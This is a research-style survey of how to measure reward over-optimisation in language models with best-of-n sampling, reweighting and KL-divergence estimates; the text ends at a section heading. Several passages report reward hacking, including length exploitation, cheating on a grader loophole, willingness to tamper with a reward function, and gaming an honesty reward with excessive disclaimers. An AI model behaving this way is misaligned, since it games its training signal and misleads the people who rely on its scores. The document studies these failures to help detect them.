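# Measuring reward over-optimisation in language models without full reinforcement learning

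## Proxy reward, gold reward and the ways to optimise against them

Reward over-optimisation happens when developers optimise a language model so hard for an imperfect score that the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls. It is a case of Goodhart's law, an adage from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Developers run into it because the qualities they want, such as helpful answers or code that works, are slow and expensive to check, so they optimise something cheaper to measure. The direct way to find out how much quality suffers is to carry out the full training run. Researchers can also use methods that need less compute, such as drawing many responses from an unchanged model and keeping the one that scores highest, reweighting a pool of samples, or training briefly on a small scale. They don't yet fully know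 how much these methods can tell them about a full run, which matters to anyone deciding whether to start one.

### The score and what it stands for

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response. Researchers call this distribution the model's *policy*. The *reference policy* is the model's policy before any optimisation against the score. At that point, the model has usually already learned to follow instructions by imitating answers that people wrote.

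The score often comes from a *reward model*, a second language model that takes in a prompt and a response and outputs one number. To train it, developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a record of which one people preferred, and adjust the model until preferred responses tend to score higher. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, ties the scores r to probabilities:

P(A preferred to B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B))

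A lead of one point therefore predicts that A wins about 73% of comparisons. Only the difference counts, so the zero point is arbitrary.

Answer length is a good running example because many reward models have got it wrong. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists exploiting writing style, especially length, as the most common form of *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the reward model instead of doing the task. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on human comparisons of long answers to open questions. It agreed with people's choices 61.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with answer length. Some link with length is reasonable, since people often prefer detail, as *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025)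 points out, and detail takes words, but nobody wanted length for its own sake.

In this example, the reward model's score is the *proxy reward*, the quantity that developers optimise. The *gold reward* is the better measure that the proxy stands in for, here a careful reader's verdict on the answer. Researchers use the gold reward to evaluate and never optimise it. It can come from human raters, hidden tests or known correct answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a larger reward model as the gold reward because human labels cost too much at the scale they needed. They also warn that even human labels can miss what people really intend, so "gold" is always relative. The proxy doesn't have to be a reward model either. For programming tasks it is usually an automatic test suite, which can also be incomplete.

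### Selecting responses and changing the model

*Best-of-n* is the simplest way to optimise a proxy. It draws n responses to a prompt from the reference policy, scores each with the proxy, and keeps the highest-scoring one. With n = 1 this is ordinary sampling, and a larger n optimises the proxy harder. Best-of-n can improve responses considerably. In *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI project on answering questions using a web browser, people preferred the best of 64 answers to the same model's ordinary answers 68% of the time.

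Best-of-16 sampling leaves the reference policy unchanged. Suppose the policy writes sixteen answers of between 80 and 200 words, and the reward model tends to score longer answers higher. Best-of-16 will then often pick one of the longest. It can return a 600-word answer only if the reference policy wrote one.

*Reinforcement learning* changes the model's weights. The model writes a batch of responses, called rollouts, and the proxy scores them. An algorithm (proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, in many of these studies) then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The updated model writes the next batch, and the cycle repeats for hundreds or thousands of steps. The changes accumulate, so the model can end up writing things that the reference policy would almost never have written.

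In experiments by Singhal and colleagues, the reference policy wrote answers averaging 100 tokens (the word pieces in which language models process text). Picking the longest of eight answers, without using a reward model, raised the average to 141. Reinforcement learning against the reward model raised it to 230. They then grouped answers by length into bands 20 tokens wide and compared scores within each band. Improvement within bands accounted for 2% of the total gain in proxy reward, and the shift to longer bands accounted for the rest.

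Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning differ most on rare behaviour. Suppose one response in 100,000 exploits a flaw in the proxy. Best-of-64 would sample such a response on roughly one prompt in 1,600. A training run with a million rollouts would sample about ten even if the model never changed, and training makes the exploit more likely each time it earns a high score. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) describes this pattern in programming tasks, where reinforcement learning can find an initially rare cheat and quickly amplify it.

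Researchers use the *KL divergence* to measure how far optimisation has moved a policy from the reference policy. For each response sampled from the optimised policy, they take the natural logarithm of how many times likelier it is under that policy than under the reference policy, then average over responses. The unit is the nat, and zero means that the two policies are identical. If a policy redraws until it gets an answer from the longest tenth of the reference policy's output, each such answer becomes ten times likelier, so the divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. Reinforcement learning usually subtracts a multiple of this divergence from the reward to keep the model close to the reference policy. For best-of-n, the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, which is why OpenAI, in a post on the mathematics of the method, considers it suitable only for small amounts of optimisation.

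### A shortfall and a fall

People use "over-optimisation" to mean either that the proxy reward has risen more than the gold reward or that further optimisation has lowered the gold reward, and confusing the two distorts comparisons between results. Suppose both rewards are on a common scale and are measured at three successive stages of optimisation. The proxy reward is 1, 2 and then 3 points above its starting value, while the gold reward is 0.6, 1.0 and then 0.7 points above its own. At the second stage, the proxy gain is twice the gold gain, but the model is still the best so far. Only at the third stage has further optimisation lowered the gold reward.

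The shortfall is the *proxy–gold gap*. *Over-optimisation* is best reserved for cases where the gold reward has passed its peak and is falling while the proxy still rises. Gao and colleagues define over-optimisation by harm to the true objective, but later in the same paper they measure it by the gap. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) similarly distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, where the measure only loses some of its usefulness among the highest-scoring cases, from a strong one, where the goal gets worse among those cases as the measure improves.

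By this standard the length example is a shortfall. Singhal and colleagues had a panel of language models, prompted to imitate human raters, compare answers from before and after training. The panel preferred the trained model's answers 58% of the time, so the gold reward went up. But training on a reward that measured only length achieved 56%, which suggests that longer answers explain most of the gain. Even that modest rise is doubtful because, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge, the panel may also favour long answers, and a gold measure that shares the proxy's flaw will not reveal it.

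### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort the ways in which optimisation breaks a proxy into four.

*Regressional* Goodhart is the mildest: whoever selects on an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. Draft a basketball team on height alone, to take the example in *Embedded Agency* (2019), and you get tall players, though not the best ones. Gao and colleagues work out the simplest case, in which the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. The expected gain in gold reward is then a fixed fraction of the gain in proxy reward:

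variance of gold / (variance of gold + variance of noise)

If the gold reward and the noise have equal variance, each extra point of proxy reward brings, on average, half a point of gold reward. The gap between the two rewards keeps widening, but the gold reward never falls. Gao and colleagues did see it fall in their experiments, so they concluded that this kind of noise could not be the only cause.

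They mainly suspected *extremal* Goodhart, in which optimisation produces outputs for which the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. For example, longer answers might really have been better among the 50-to-300-word answers that the raters saw. The reward model would then learn that longer is better and keep rewarding length at 2,000 words, where this is no longer true. This effect is harder to predict than the regressional kind, because there may be no sign of a problem until the policy produces such outputs.

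In *causal* Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are correlated for a reason that acting on the proxy does not change. Well-informed answers tend to be long, so length correlates with quality, but padding a thin answer adds no information. Manheim and Garrabrant reserve the causal effect for interventions and say that pure selection among existing cases yields only the regressional and extremal kinds. By this definition, best-of-n cannot produce causal Goodhart, but reinforcement learning can, because it can teach a model to pad. Gao and colleagues use the term more loosely and apply it to selection as well. If the strict definition is right, best-of-n measurements will miss some of what goes wrong in a full reinforcement learning run, however large n is.

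*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals. In the usual example, which may be a legend, British officials in India offered a bounty for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. Gao and colleagues did not study this effect in 2022 because they thought their models were too weak to actively manipulate a proxy, and they warned that their results might not hold once models could. It no longer looks safe to assume that models are too weak. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a large model that the company deliberately trained on 80 flawed reinforcement-learning environments, each a set of tasks with a program that grades them. In later simulations, the model was willing to tamper with its own reward function. Another language model simulated all the tool calls, so these tests show a willingness to tamper but no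 actual tampering.

### Why measure before a full run

The plainest reason to avoid full reinforcement learning is the amount of compute it takes. To study when cheating takes over, Deng and colleagues trained models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, on programming problems with a planted loophole. In one version, the grader also accepted any solution that passed a test function the model had written for itself. Their 325 runs used about 9,000 GPU-hours. Repeating that at the scale of a commercial model would take far too much compute just to compare a few dozen training recipes.

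A single full run is also weaker evidence than one might expect from something so expensive. Deng and colleagues repeated runs with identical settings and different random seeds, and found that the *hacking onset*, the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts cheated, varied considerably. Even the median of five real runs differed from the median of five other runs of the same recipe by 24% on average. Best-of-n avoids this source of variation because it doesn't train the policy. *WebGPT* notes that it also has no training settings to tune. Drawing more samples makes the estimate more stable.

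Loopholes in rewards are also hard to find in advance. Anthropic used automated review on all its environments before and during training, but problems still got through. In February 2026 it rolled back three days of training on one model after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had been adding excessive disclaimers to game a reward meant to encourage honesty. By spring the company was building environments faster than it could vet them, and "reward hacks and misconfigurations started outpacing our ability to filter or fix them". It froze changes to its environments for about a month from April and, during the freeze, flagged more than 10% of those in use for various faults. Human reviewers had dismissed some flagged environments as false alarms. In a follow-up on security incidents that came to light that summer, Anthropic added that its audits before release had given no warning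 of misalignment so severe, and that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.

Deng and colleagues cite Anthropic's August post as a reason to forecast hacking instead of relying on repairs. The argument seems sound, within limits. Comparing proxy and gold reward doesn't require a list of known loopholes and can reveal a problem before anyone knows what it is, but only if the gold measure catches the fault.

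Fixing a known loophole, such as a preference for long answers, can open another. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics questions. An older one still gave wordy answers an advantage. Several newer ones, whose makers had curated the training data to remove that preference, penalised wordiness so heavily that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, added an explicit length penalty to reinforcement learning on a 3-billion-parameter model. Its answers became shorter, but it also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions, which did not happen in the runs without the penalty.

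Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test responses can reliably show whether a correction to a reward has removed a bias or only displaced it, even if the tester knows the true reward. A displaced bias shows up only in the responses that optimisation makes more likely. They therefore recommend checking a corrected reward by optimising against it, with best-of-n or training, from at least two different reference policies.

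## How much selection best-of-n applies

To compare best-of-n with a reinforcement learning run, researchers need to know how strongly each has optimised the proxy. For best-of-n, they can derive most of this mathematically, because the method only draws independent samples and ranks them.

### From n draws to a distribution

Take any response y. Let F be the probability that one sample from the reference policy scores no higher than y, and F⁻ the probability that it scores strictly lower. The winner of n draws scores no higher than y only if all n draws do, which happens with probability Fⁿ. By the same reasoning, the winner scores strictly lower than y with probability (F⁻)ⁿ. Subtracting leaves the chance that the winner is y itself:

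P(best-of-n returns y) = Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a policy with finitely many possible responses, all with different scores.

Suppose a policy can give only three answers to a prompt: a short one with probability 0.3, a medium one with probability 0.6 and a long one with probability 0.1. The reward model scores longer answers higher, so the cumulative probability F is 0.3, 0.9 and 1 respectively. Best-of-4 then returns the short answer with probability 0.3⁴ = 0.008, the medium one with probability 0.9⁴ − 0.3⁴ = 0.648, and the long one with probability 1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.344. This makes the long answer 3.4 times as likely as before, while the short one is almost never returned.

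If every response is very improbable, as with long texts, the expression is close to n × Fⁿ⁻¹ times the response's original probability. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui et al., 2024) uses this form to treat best-of-n as a reweighting of the reference policy. The weight never exceeds n, so best-of-64 can't make any response more than 64 times likelier. It also depends on the reward scores only through their ranking, so best-of-4 would behave identically whether the long answer scored one point above the medium one or a thousand.

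### Win rate and KL divergence

The win rate is the share of comparisons in which best-of-n's response outscores one ordinary sample, with ties counting half. Each comparison uses n + 1 samples, n for best-of-n and one for its opponent. Without ties, each sample is equally likely to score highest, so best-of-n wins with probability n/(n + 1). Ties lower the win rate, and Beirami and colleagues prove that n/(n + 1) is an upper bound. In the three-answer example, best-of-4 wins 72% of the time instead of 80%, because both sides often produce the same medium answer.

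These comparisons are decided by the proxy's own scores, so a high win rate is not evidence of quality. Best-of-64 wins up to 98.5% of comparisons when its own reward model scores them, but *WebGPT*'s best-of-64 answers won only 68% with human judges.

The usual formula for the KL divergence takes a few more steps. Assume that scores vary continuously, and label each response with u, the share of the reference policy's samples that it outscores. For ordinary samples, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n samples, u has density n × uⁿ⁻¹, which is also the factor by which the response has become likelier. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over best-of-n's output. The average of ln u over that output is −1/n, so

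KL = ln n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

| n | Highest possible win rate | KL from the formula (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 0.64 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 5.91 |
| 60,000 | 99.998% | 10.0 |

Because selection grows logarithmically with n, heavy optimisation takes a very large number of samples. Once n is large, ten times as many samples add about 2.3 nats, and reaching 20 nats would take some 1.3 billion samples for each prompt. The last row of the table comes from a comparison by OpenAI, whose reinforcement learning runs on tasks such as summarisation typically reached about 10 nats before the gold reward began to fall. Best-of-n needs about 60,000 samples per prompt to reach 10 nats. Few experimenters can generate that many, so a practical best-of-n measurement may stop before the point where the gold reward would begin to fall in a full run.

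### Where the formula overstates the drift

Beirami and colleagues show that the KL formula is only an upper bound, though researchers treated it as exact for years. The formula in OpenAI's post requires a distribution with no point masses, meaning that no single response has a probability above zero. No language model meets this condition, since every model can write the same response twice.

Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Best-of-n returns the worse output only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. At n = 4 the true divergence is 0.46 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. As n grows, the probability of returning the better output rises from 1/2 towards 1, so the divergence approaches but never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 10 nats at n = 60,000. More generally, the divergence cannot exceed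 the logarithm of one over the original model's probability of producing the best response, because best-of-n can do no more than return that response every time.

The formula's error depends on how likely the samples are to repeat. Let δ be the probability of the policy's most likely response. Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula overshoots by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, so it is accurate when n²δ is much less than 1. The square appears because n samples contain about n²/2 pairs, and any pair may be identical. For best-of-64, δ below about one in 80,000 keeps the error under 0.1 nats. A paragraph of free text easily meets that condition, but a short factual answer doesn't. In their tests of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already noticeably too high at n of about 20.

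The condition also assumes that no two responses have the same score. Beirami and colleagues call this assumption "fairly non-restrictive", which is reasonable for a reward model that outputs a decimal number, but not for a test suite that only passes or fails a program. If a fifth of the policy's programs pass, best-of-n can at most pick a passing one. Its divergence from the policy then stays below ln 5, or about 1.6 nats, even if the policy never writes the same program twice.

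Where repeats are the problem, Beirami and colleagues offer an estimator. It takes a response that best-of-n has returned and looks up its probability ε under the reference policy, which language models can report. Let q = 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, the chance that n draws include that response at least once. The estimate is

q × ln(q/ε) + (1 − q) × [ln n + (n − 1) ln(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n]

averaged over many returned responses. If the response is so rare that n draws would hardly ever include it, q is near zero and the estimate reduces to the old formula. If n draws would almost certainly include it, the estimate is close to ln(1/ε), the ceiling described above. In the two-output example it gives 0.50 nats at n = 4, much nearer the true 0.46. Beirami and colleagues prove that it never exceeds the old formula. They only conjecture that its average never falls below the true divergence, on the strength of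 tens of thousands of random numerical trials.

The estimate can be very noisy when the best response is rare. In another of their examples, the highest-scoring of five responses has probability one in 10,000 and the other four are equally likely. The true divergence levels off near 1.4 nats until n approaches 10,000, when the rare response starts to appear among the samples and the divergence rises again, towards 9.2 nats. An exploit that the reference policy almost never produces would have the same effect. A flat stretch in a best-of-n curve is therefore weak evidence that a larger n would change little.

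Published plots that use the formula overstate the drift of each best-of-n result. As Beirami and colleagues point out, this makes best-of-n look less efficient than it is. It also makes any peak in gold reward appear to occur at more drift than it did.

### Exponential tilting

KL-penalised reinforcement learning looks for the policy π that maximises

average proxy reward − β × KL(π from the reference policy)

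where β sets the price of drift. The best possible policy has a closed form. It multiplies each response's original probability by the exponential of its reward over β, then divides by a constant Z so that the probabilities sum to 1:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Under *exponential tilting* with β = 1, if one response scores one point more than another, its probability relative to the other's rises by a factor of e, about 2.7. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000.

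*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) contains a short proof. Rearranging the formula for π* gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z. Put this in place of the reward in the objective, and the terms in π_ref cancel, leaving

objective = β ln Z − β × KL(π from π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is a penalty that is zero only when π equals the tilted policy π*, so π* is the unique optimum.

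The optimal tilted policy is much easier to write down than to sample from. Choosing even one token would require summing the tilted weights of all possible continuations, and Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) note in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that the number of continuations grows exponentially with length. Researchers therefore have to approximate the policy to study how it would behave.

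### Reweighting a stored pool

One approximation needs only a pool of N responses that the researcher has drawn from the reference policy and scored. Each response i gets the weight

wᵢ = exp(rᵢ/β) / (sum of exp(rⱼ/β) over the pool)

The weighted average of the gold scores then estimates the gold reward of the tilted policy, and the unknown Z cancels out. Changing β means recomputing the weights but requires no new samples, so one pool yields a curve from light to heavy optimisation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use both tilting and best-of-n to optimise their proxy reward models.

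The weights also give an estimate of the tilted policy's KL divergence, which is ln N minus their entropy, −Σ wᵢ ln wᵢ. The estimate is zero when the weights are equal and approaches ln N when one response dominates. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) proves that on average the estimate exceeds the true divergence by less than ln 2, whatever the size of the pool. The paper's numerical search suggests that the largest average overshoot is closer to 0.15 nats.

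Nothing comparable prevents an estimate that is too low. A pool of 10,000 responses can never give an estimate above 9.2 nats, even if the true tilted policy is at 15. The gold estimate deteriorates well before that limit, because at 6 nats the weights are as concentrated as if only 25 responses counted. Phan and colleagues also prove that a policy that draws a fresh pool each time and picks from it by these weights never drifts further than the true tilted policy. A finite pool therefore tends to simulate weaker optimisation than the researcher intended.

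A sampled pool can miss a rare exploit that the tilted policy would produce most of the time. Suppose one response in 100,000 exploits a flaw and scores 1.5 points above the rest, which all score the same, and β is 0.1. The exploit's weight rises by a factor of e¹⁵, about 3.3 million, so the tilted policy produces it 97% of the time. But a pool of 10,000 responses has a 90% chance of not containing it. Reweighting such a pool would leave all the weights equal, so the measured drift would be zero.

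*Soft best-of-n* uses the same weights to generate responses. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (Verdun and colleagues, 2025) defines it as drawing n responses and returning one at random, with probability proportional to exp(r/β). As β approaches zero, the method becomes ordinary best-of-n, which always returns the highest-scoring response. As β grows large, all n responses become equally likely and the output is that of the reference policy. Khalaf and colleagues adjust β to stop before over-optimisation sets in.

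If β stays fixed while n grows, soft best-of-n converges to the tilted policy, and the divergence between them shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For rewards between 0 and 1, Verdun and colleagues bound this divergence by sinh²(1/(2β))/n. With n = 1,000 and β = 0.2, the bound is 0.04 nats. Halving β to 0.1 raises it to 5.5 nats, which is too large to guarantee that the two policies are close.

### When best-of-n and tilting agree

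The three-answer policy shows how ordinary best-of-n differs from tilting. If the short, medium and long answers score 0, 1 and 2, best-of-4 drifts by 0.45 nats and earns an average score of 1.34. A tilted policy with the same drift has β of about 0.63 and earns 1.37. It returns both the long answer (42% of the time against 34%) and the short one (5% against 1%) more often than best-of-4 does. If the long answer's score rises to 10 and β stays the same, the tilted policy returns the long answer almost every time, while best-of-4 doesn't change because the answers are still ranked in the same order.

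This difference matters for over-optimisation because a flawed reward model may give a few responses absurdly high scores. The size of such an error affects tilting but not best-of-n.

Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, work out when best-of-n and tilting coincide exactly at a finite n. Best-of-n weights a response by Fⁿ⁻¹, where F is the share of samples scoring at or below it, and tilting weights it by exp(r/β), so the two agree only if ln F increases linearly with the reward. Scores must then have a fixed maximum, and F must shrink by a constant factor with each point below it. Bell-shaped scores don't meet this condition because F is already close to 1 at high scores, so best-of-n's weight levels off while the tilted weight keeps growing.

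The best-known argument that the two methods are equivalent concerns very long responses. In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) consider a model that chooses each of m tokens independently, and a reward that sums a score for each token. They let n grow as exp(mδ), where δ is now the fixed amount of drift allowed per token. As m goes to infinity, the KL divergence per token between best-of-n and the tilted policy goes to zero. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the result to models in which each token depends on a limited number of previous ones, with a reward that adds up over neighbouring contexts.

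Both results are weaker than "equivalent" suggests. Because they divide the divergence between the two policies by the answer length m, the total divergence could still grow with length, only more slowly than length does. The required n is also impractically large. At a tenth of a nat per token, a 100-token answer needs about 22,000 samples and a 500-token answer needs more than 10²¹. Real reward models also don't add up scores token by token.

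Numerical checks are more encouraging. With random probabilities and rewards over more than 1,000 possible outputs, Yang and colleagues found that best-of-n stayed within 0.01 nats of the tilted policy with the same KL budget for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten possible outputs, the gap stayed below 0.5 nats. But random rewards are unlikely to resemble a reward model with a systematic flaw, so these checks support using best-of-n as a stand-in for the tilted policy mainly when the proxy has no such flaw.

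Khalaf and colleagues get closer to the tilted policy with a small change to best-of-n, which they call Best-of-Poisson. It draws a number from a Poisson distribution, adds one, generates that many samples and keeps the best. If scores are uniformly distributed, it needs at most 0.007 nats more drift than the tilted policy to reach the same average reward. They argue that assuming uniform scores is not very restrictive, because scores can always be converted to ranks. But converting to ranks changes the target, and a training run that optimises the raw scores will still respond to their size.

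### Whether training reaches the optimum

All these methods imitate full reinforcement learning only if the trained policy reaches the tilted optimum. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that KL-penalised training is the same problem as fitting a model to the tilted policy. Such a fit is usually approximate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, calls the closed form an "idealized finite-action calculation" and describes PPO as one approximate way to optimise the objective. PPO learns only from the responses it samples, and developers stop it after a limited number of steps.

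A run can score close to the optimum on the training objective and still produce a policy far from the tilted policy. A policy's shortfall on that objective equals β times its KL divergence from the optimal policy, by the identity above, which *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) also derives. With β = 0.02, a policy that falls 0.1 points short may be 5 nats away, which is more than the formula allows for the entire drift of best-of-64. If developers drop the KL penalty, the closed form is even less useful, because its limit as β goes to zero is a policy that always writes the highest-scoring response it can.

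Along the family of tilted policies, proxy reward always rises with KL divergence, but results from real runs also scatter. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compares PPO with a newer algorithm on summarisation and dialogue, using a range of KL penalties. The final proxy reward did not rise steadily with the final KL divergence, which the paper attributes to statistical noise in training. A single run that departs from the reweighted curve may therefore reflect that noise as much as an error in the curve.

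## How the proxy and gold curves are measured

Researchers compute both curves from one stored pool of the reference policy's responses. The curves show how the proxy and gold rewards change as optimisation gets stronger.

### The procedure

For best-of-n, the measurement has six steps:

1. Choose prompts that played no part in training the proxy.
2. Draw N responses to each prompt from the reference policy.
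3. Score every response with both the proxy and the gold measure.
4. For each n from 1 to N, estimate the average proxy score and the average gold score of the response that best-of-n would return.
5. Average over prompts and plot both curves against n, KL divergence or proxy score.
6. Read off where the gold reward peaks, how wide the proxy–gold gap is, and how much gold reward has gone by the largest n.

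Aouad and colleagues sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts, just over a million in total. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the gold scores. They capped responses at 1,024 tokens, so their pool can't show how a proxy would score longer ones. The sampling settings should therefore match those of the training run that the measurement is meant to predict.

The choice of horizontal axis depends on the comparison. Plotting against n shows how many samples the selection uses. KL divergence is the usual axis for comparing proxies, with its estimate corrected when responses repeat or their scores tie. Proxy score suits comparisons with reinforcement learning, because Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n and reinforcement learning look much more alike on that axis than on KL divergence.

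Researchers can test another proxy by reusing the responses and their gold scores and computing only new proxy scores. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) used four reward models to score and select from the same 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. Any difference between the four curves therefore comes from the reward models.

### Averaging over every subset

The obvious way to carry out step 4 is to draw n responses, record the gold score of the one with the highest proxy score, and repeat. *WebGPT* calls this "very wasteful" because each set of n responses gives only one estimate, and only for that n. One fresh trial at every n up to 8,192 would take 33.6 million responses per prompt, and each point on the curve would still come from a single trial.

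*WebGPT* instead averages over every possible subset of n responses from the stored N. Nobody has to list the subsets. Sort the responses by proxy score, from rank 1 (lowest) to rank N (highest). The response of rank i wins a subset only if the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 responses below it. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, that happens in C(i−1, n−1) of the C(N, n) subsets, so

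estimated gold reward at n = sum over i from n to N of [C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n)] × (gold score of the response of rank i)

Each subset is a fair trial of best-of-n, so the estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many possible pools is the true value. Replacing the gold scores with proxy scores gives the proxy curve.

Suppose a pool holds four responses with proxy scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and gold scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4, respectively.

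| n | Weights on ranks 1 to 4 | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 2.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0, 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 | 3.33 | 0.583 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1/4, 3/4 | 3.75 | 0.525 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 4.00 | 0.40 |

The gold reward peaks at n = 2. By n = 4 it has fallen by 0.183 and is below its starting value, so best-of-4 does worse here than an ordinary sample. The fall is caused by the top-ranked response, which the proxy scores highest although its gold score is only 0.4. Gui and colleagues prove that, in general, the gold curve can change direction only if the gold scores, averaged over prompts at each rank, also change direction. Anyone who finds a fall in the gold curve can therefore look for its cause among the top-ranked responses.

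Sorting responses with tied proxy scores may distort the curve. If a file lists correct programs first, for example, they may all end up at one end of a tied group. Gui and colleagues avoid this by giving each response in a tied group the group's average gold score, which is equivalent to breaking ties at random.

Programming benchmarks use a similar estimator for pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives both formulas and notes that they coincide when rewards are pass or fail. But pass@k assumes a selector that always recognises a success, so it never decreases as k grows. For the four responses above, a perfect selector would get a reward of 0.9 at n = 4, while selecting by the proxy gives 0.4. Plotting the perfect selector's reward beside the gold curve helps to show whether a low gold reward comes from poor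 selection by the proxy or from a lack of better responses in the pool.

The curve also has to stop at N, the size of the sample pool, because no general method can extend it further without bias. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that no unbiased estimator of pass@k exists with fewer than k samples, and pass@k is a special case of best-of-n.

### Putting two rewards on one scale

Reward model scores have no natural zero or unit, so researchers must rescale them before measuring a gap. Gao and colleagues subtracted the reference policy's average score, which makes both curves start at zero, and divided the gold scores by their standard deviation. They then recalibrated each proxy by scaling its scores so that the preference probabilities they implied matched the gold model's as closely as possible. The proxies needed this because their training labels recorded which response the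 gold model scored higher but not by how much. Aouad and colleagues did not recalibrate the proxies. They measured gains from each prompt's average and divided the gold and proxy scores by separate standard deviations. In the four-response example, their method gives a gap of 0.42 standard deviations at n = 2 and 1.73 at n = 4.

The choice of scaling method can change the size of the gap considerably. In the earlier example, where the proxy's noise has the same variance as the gold reward, the gold gain is 50% of the proxy gain on raw scores and 71% when each score is in units of its own standard deviation. Recalibration would roughly halve the proxy scores and almost eliminate the gap. The responses are the same in all three cases, so gaps from studies that scale scores differently are not comparable.

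Unlike the gap between the proxy and gold curves, the position of the gold peak and the loss of gold reward after it don't depend on how the proxy is scaled, because best-of-n uses only the proxy's ranking of the samples. This is a good reason to report the peak and the loss alongside any gap.

### How much data a point on the curve rests on

The top-ranked response has weight n/N. At n = N/10 it has a tenth of the weight, and the estimate for that prompt is about as stable as an average of 19 responses. At n = N/2 the estimate is about as stable as an average of three. At n = N only one response per prompt counts, so the last point on a curve like Aouad and colleagues' depends on 128 responses out of a million.

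The plot may look smooth at the right-hand end even when it is wrong there, because neighbouring points share most of their responses and their errors move together. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) derives the exact variance of related estimators, accounting for the samples that different subsets share. For pass@k, *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) finds that drawing two to four times k samples gives a stable enough estimate. That advice relies on averaging over many problems (974 in one of its benchmarks), because a quarter to a half of the weight on each problem still falls on one sample. With a hundred or so prompts and an unbounded gold score, a larger multiple of k seems wise.

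More responses per prompt do little for another kind of uncertainty, which comes from the choice of prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the prompts in a test as a random sample from all the prompts that its designers could have used. Responses to one prompt resemble each other, so an interval that counts every response as independent is too narrow. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the standard correction, which divides the number of responses by the *design effect*:

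design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of responses per prompt and ρ is the correlation between responses to the same prompt. With m = 8,192 and ρ = 0.1, a million responses contain about as much information about the average score as 1,280 independent ones. Doubling the number of prompts would double that figure and make the curve more precise. Doubling m would hardly change the figure and would mainly extend the curve to higher n.

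Prompts can resemble each other too. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. Prompts written from a few templates would have the same problem, so the template would be the right unit to count.

Gui and colleagues compute their intervals by resampling whole prompts, each with all its responses, and recalculating the curve 2,000 times. Miller considers this kind of resampling unnecessary for a simple average over many questions but accepts it for complicated estimators, which include the height of a peak. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the simpler formula, which relies on the central limit theorem, for sets of fewer than a few hundred data points. The loss after the peak is best measured by calculating the change within each prompt and then averaging the changes. This reduces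 the noise from differences in prompt difficulty, which is Miller's argument for comparing two models question by question.

### Finding a peak that isn't there

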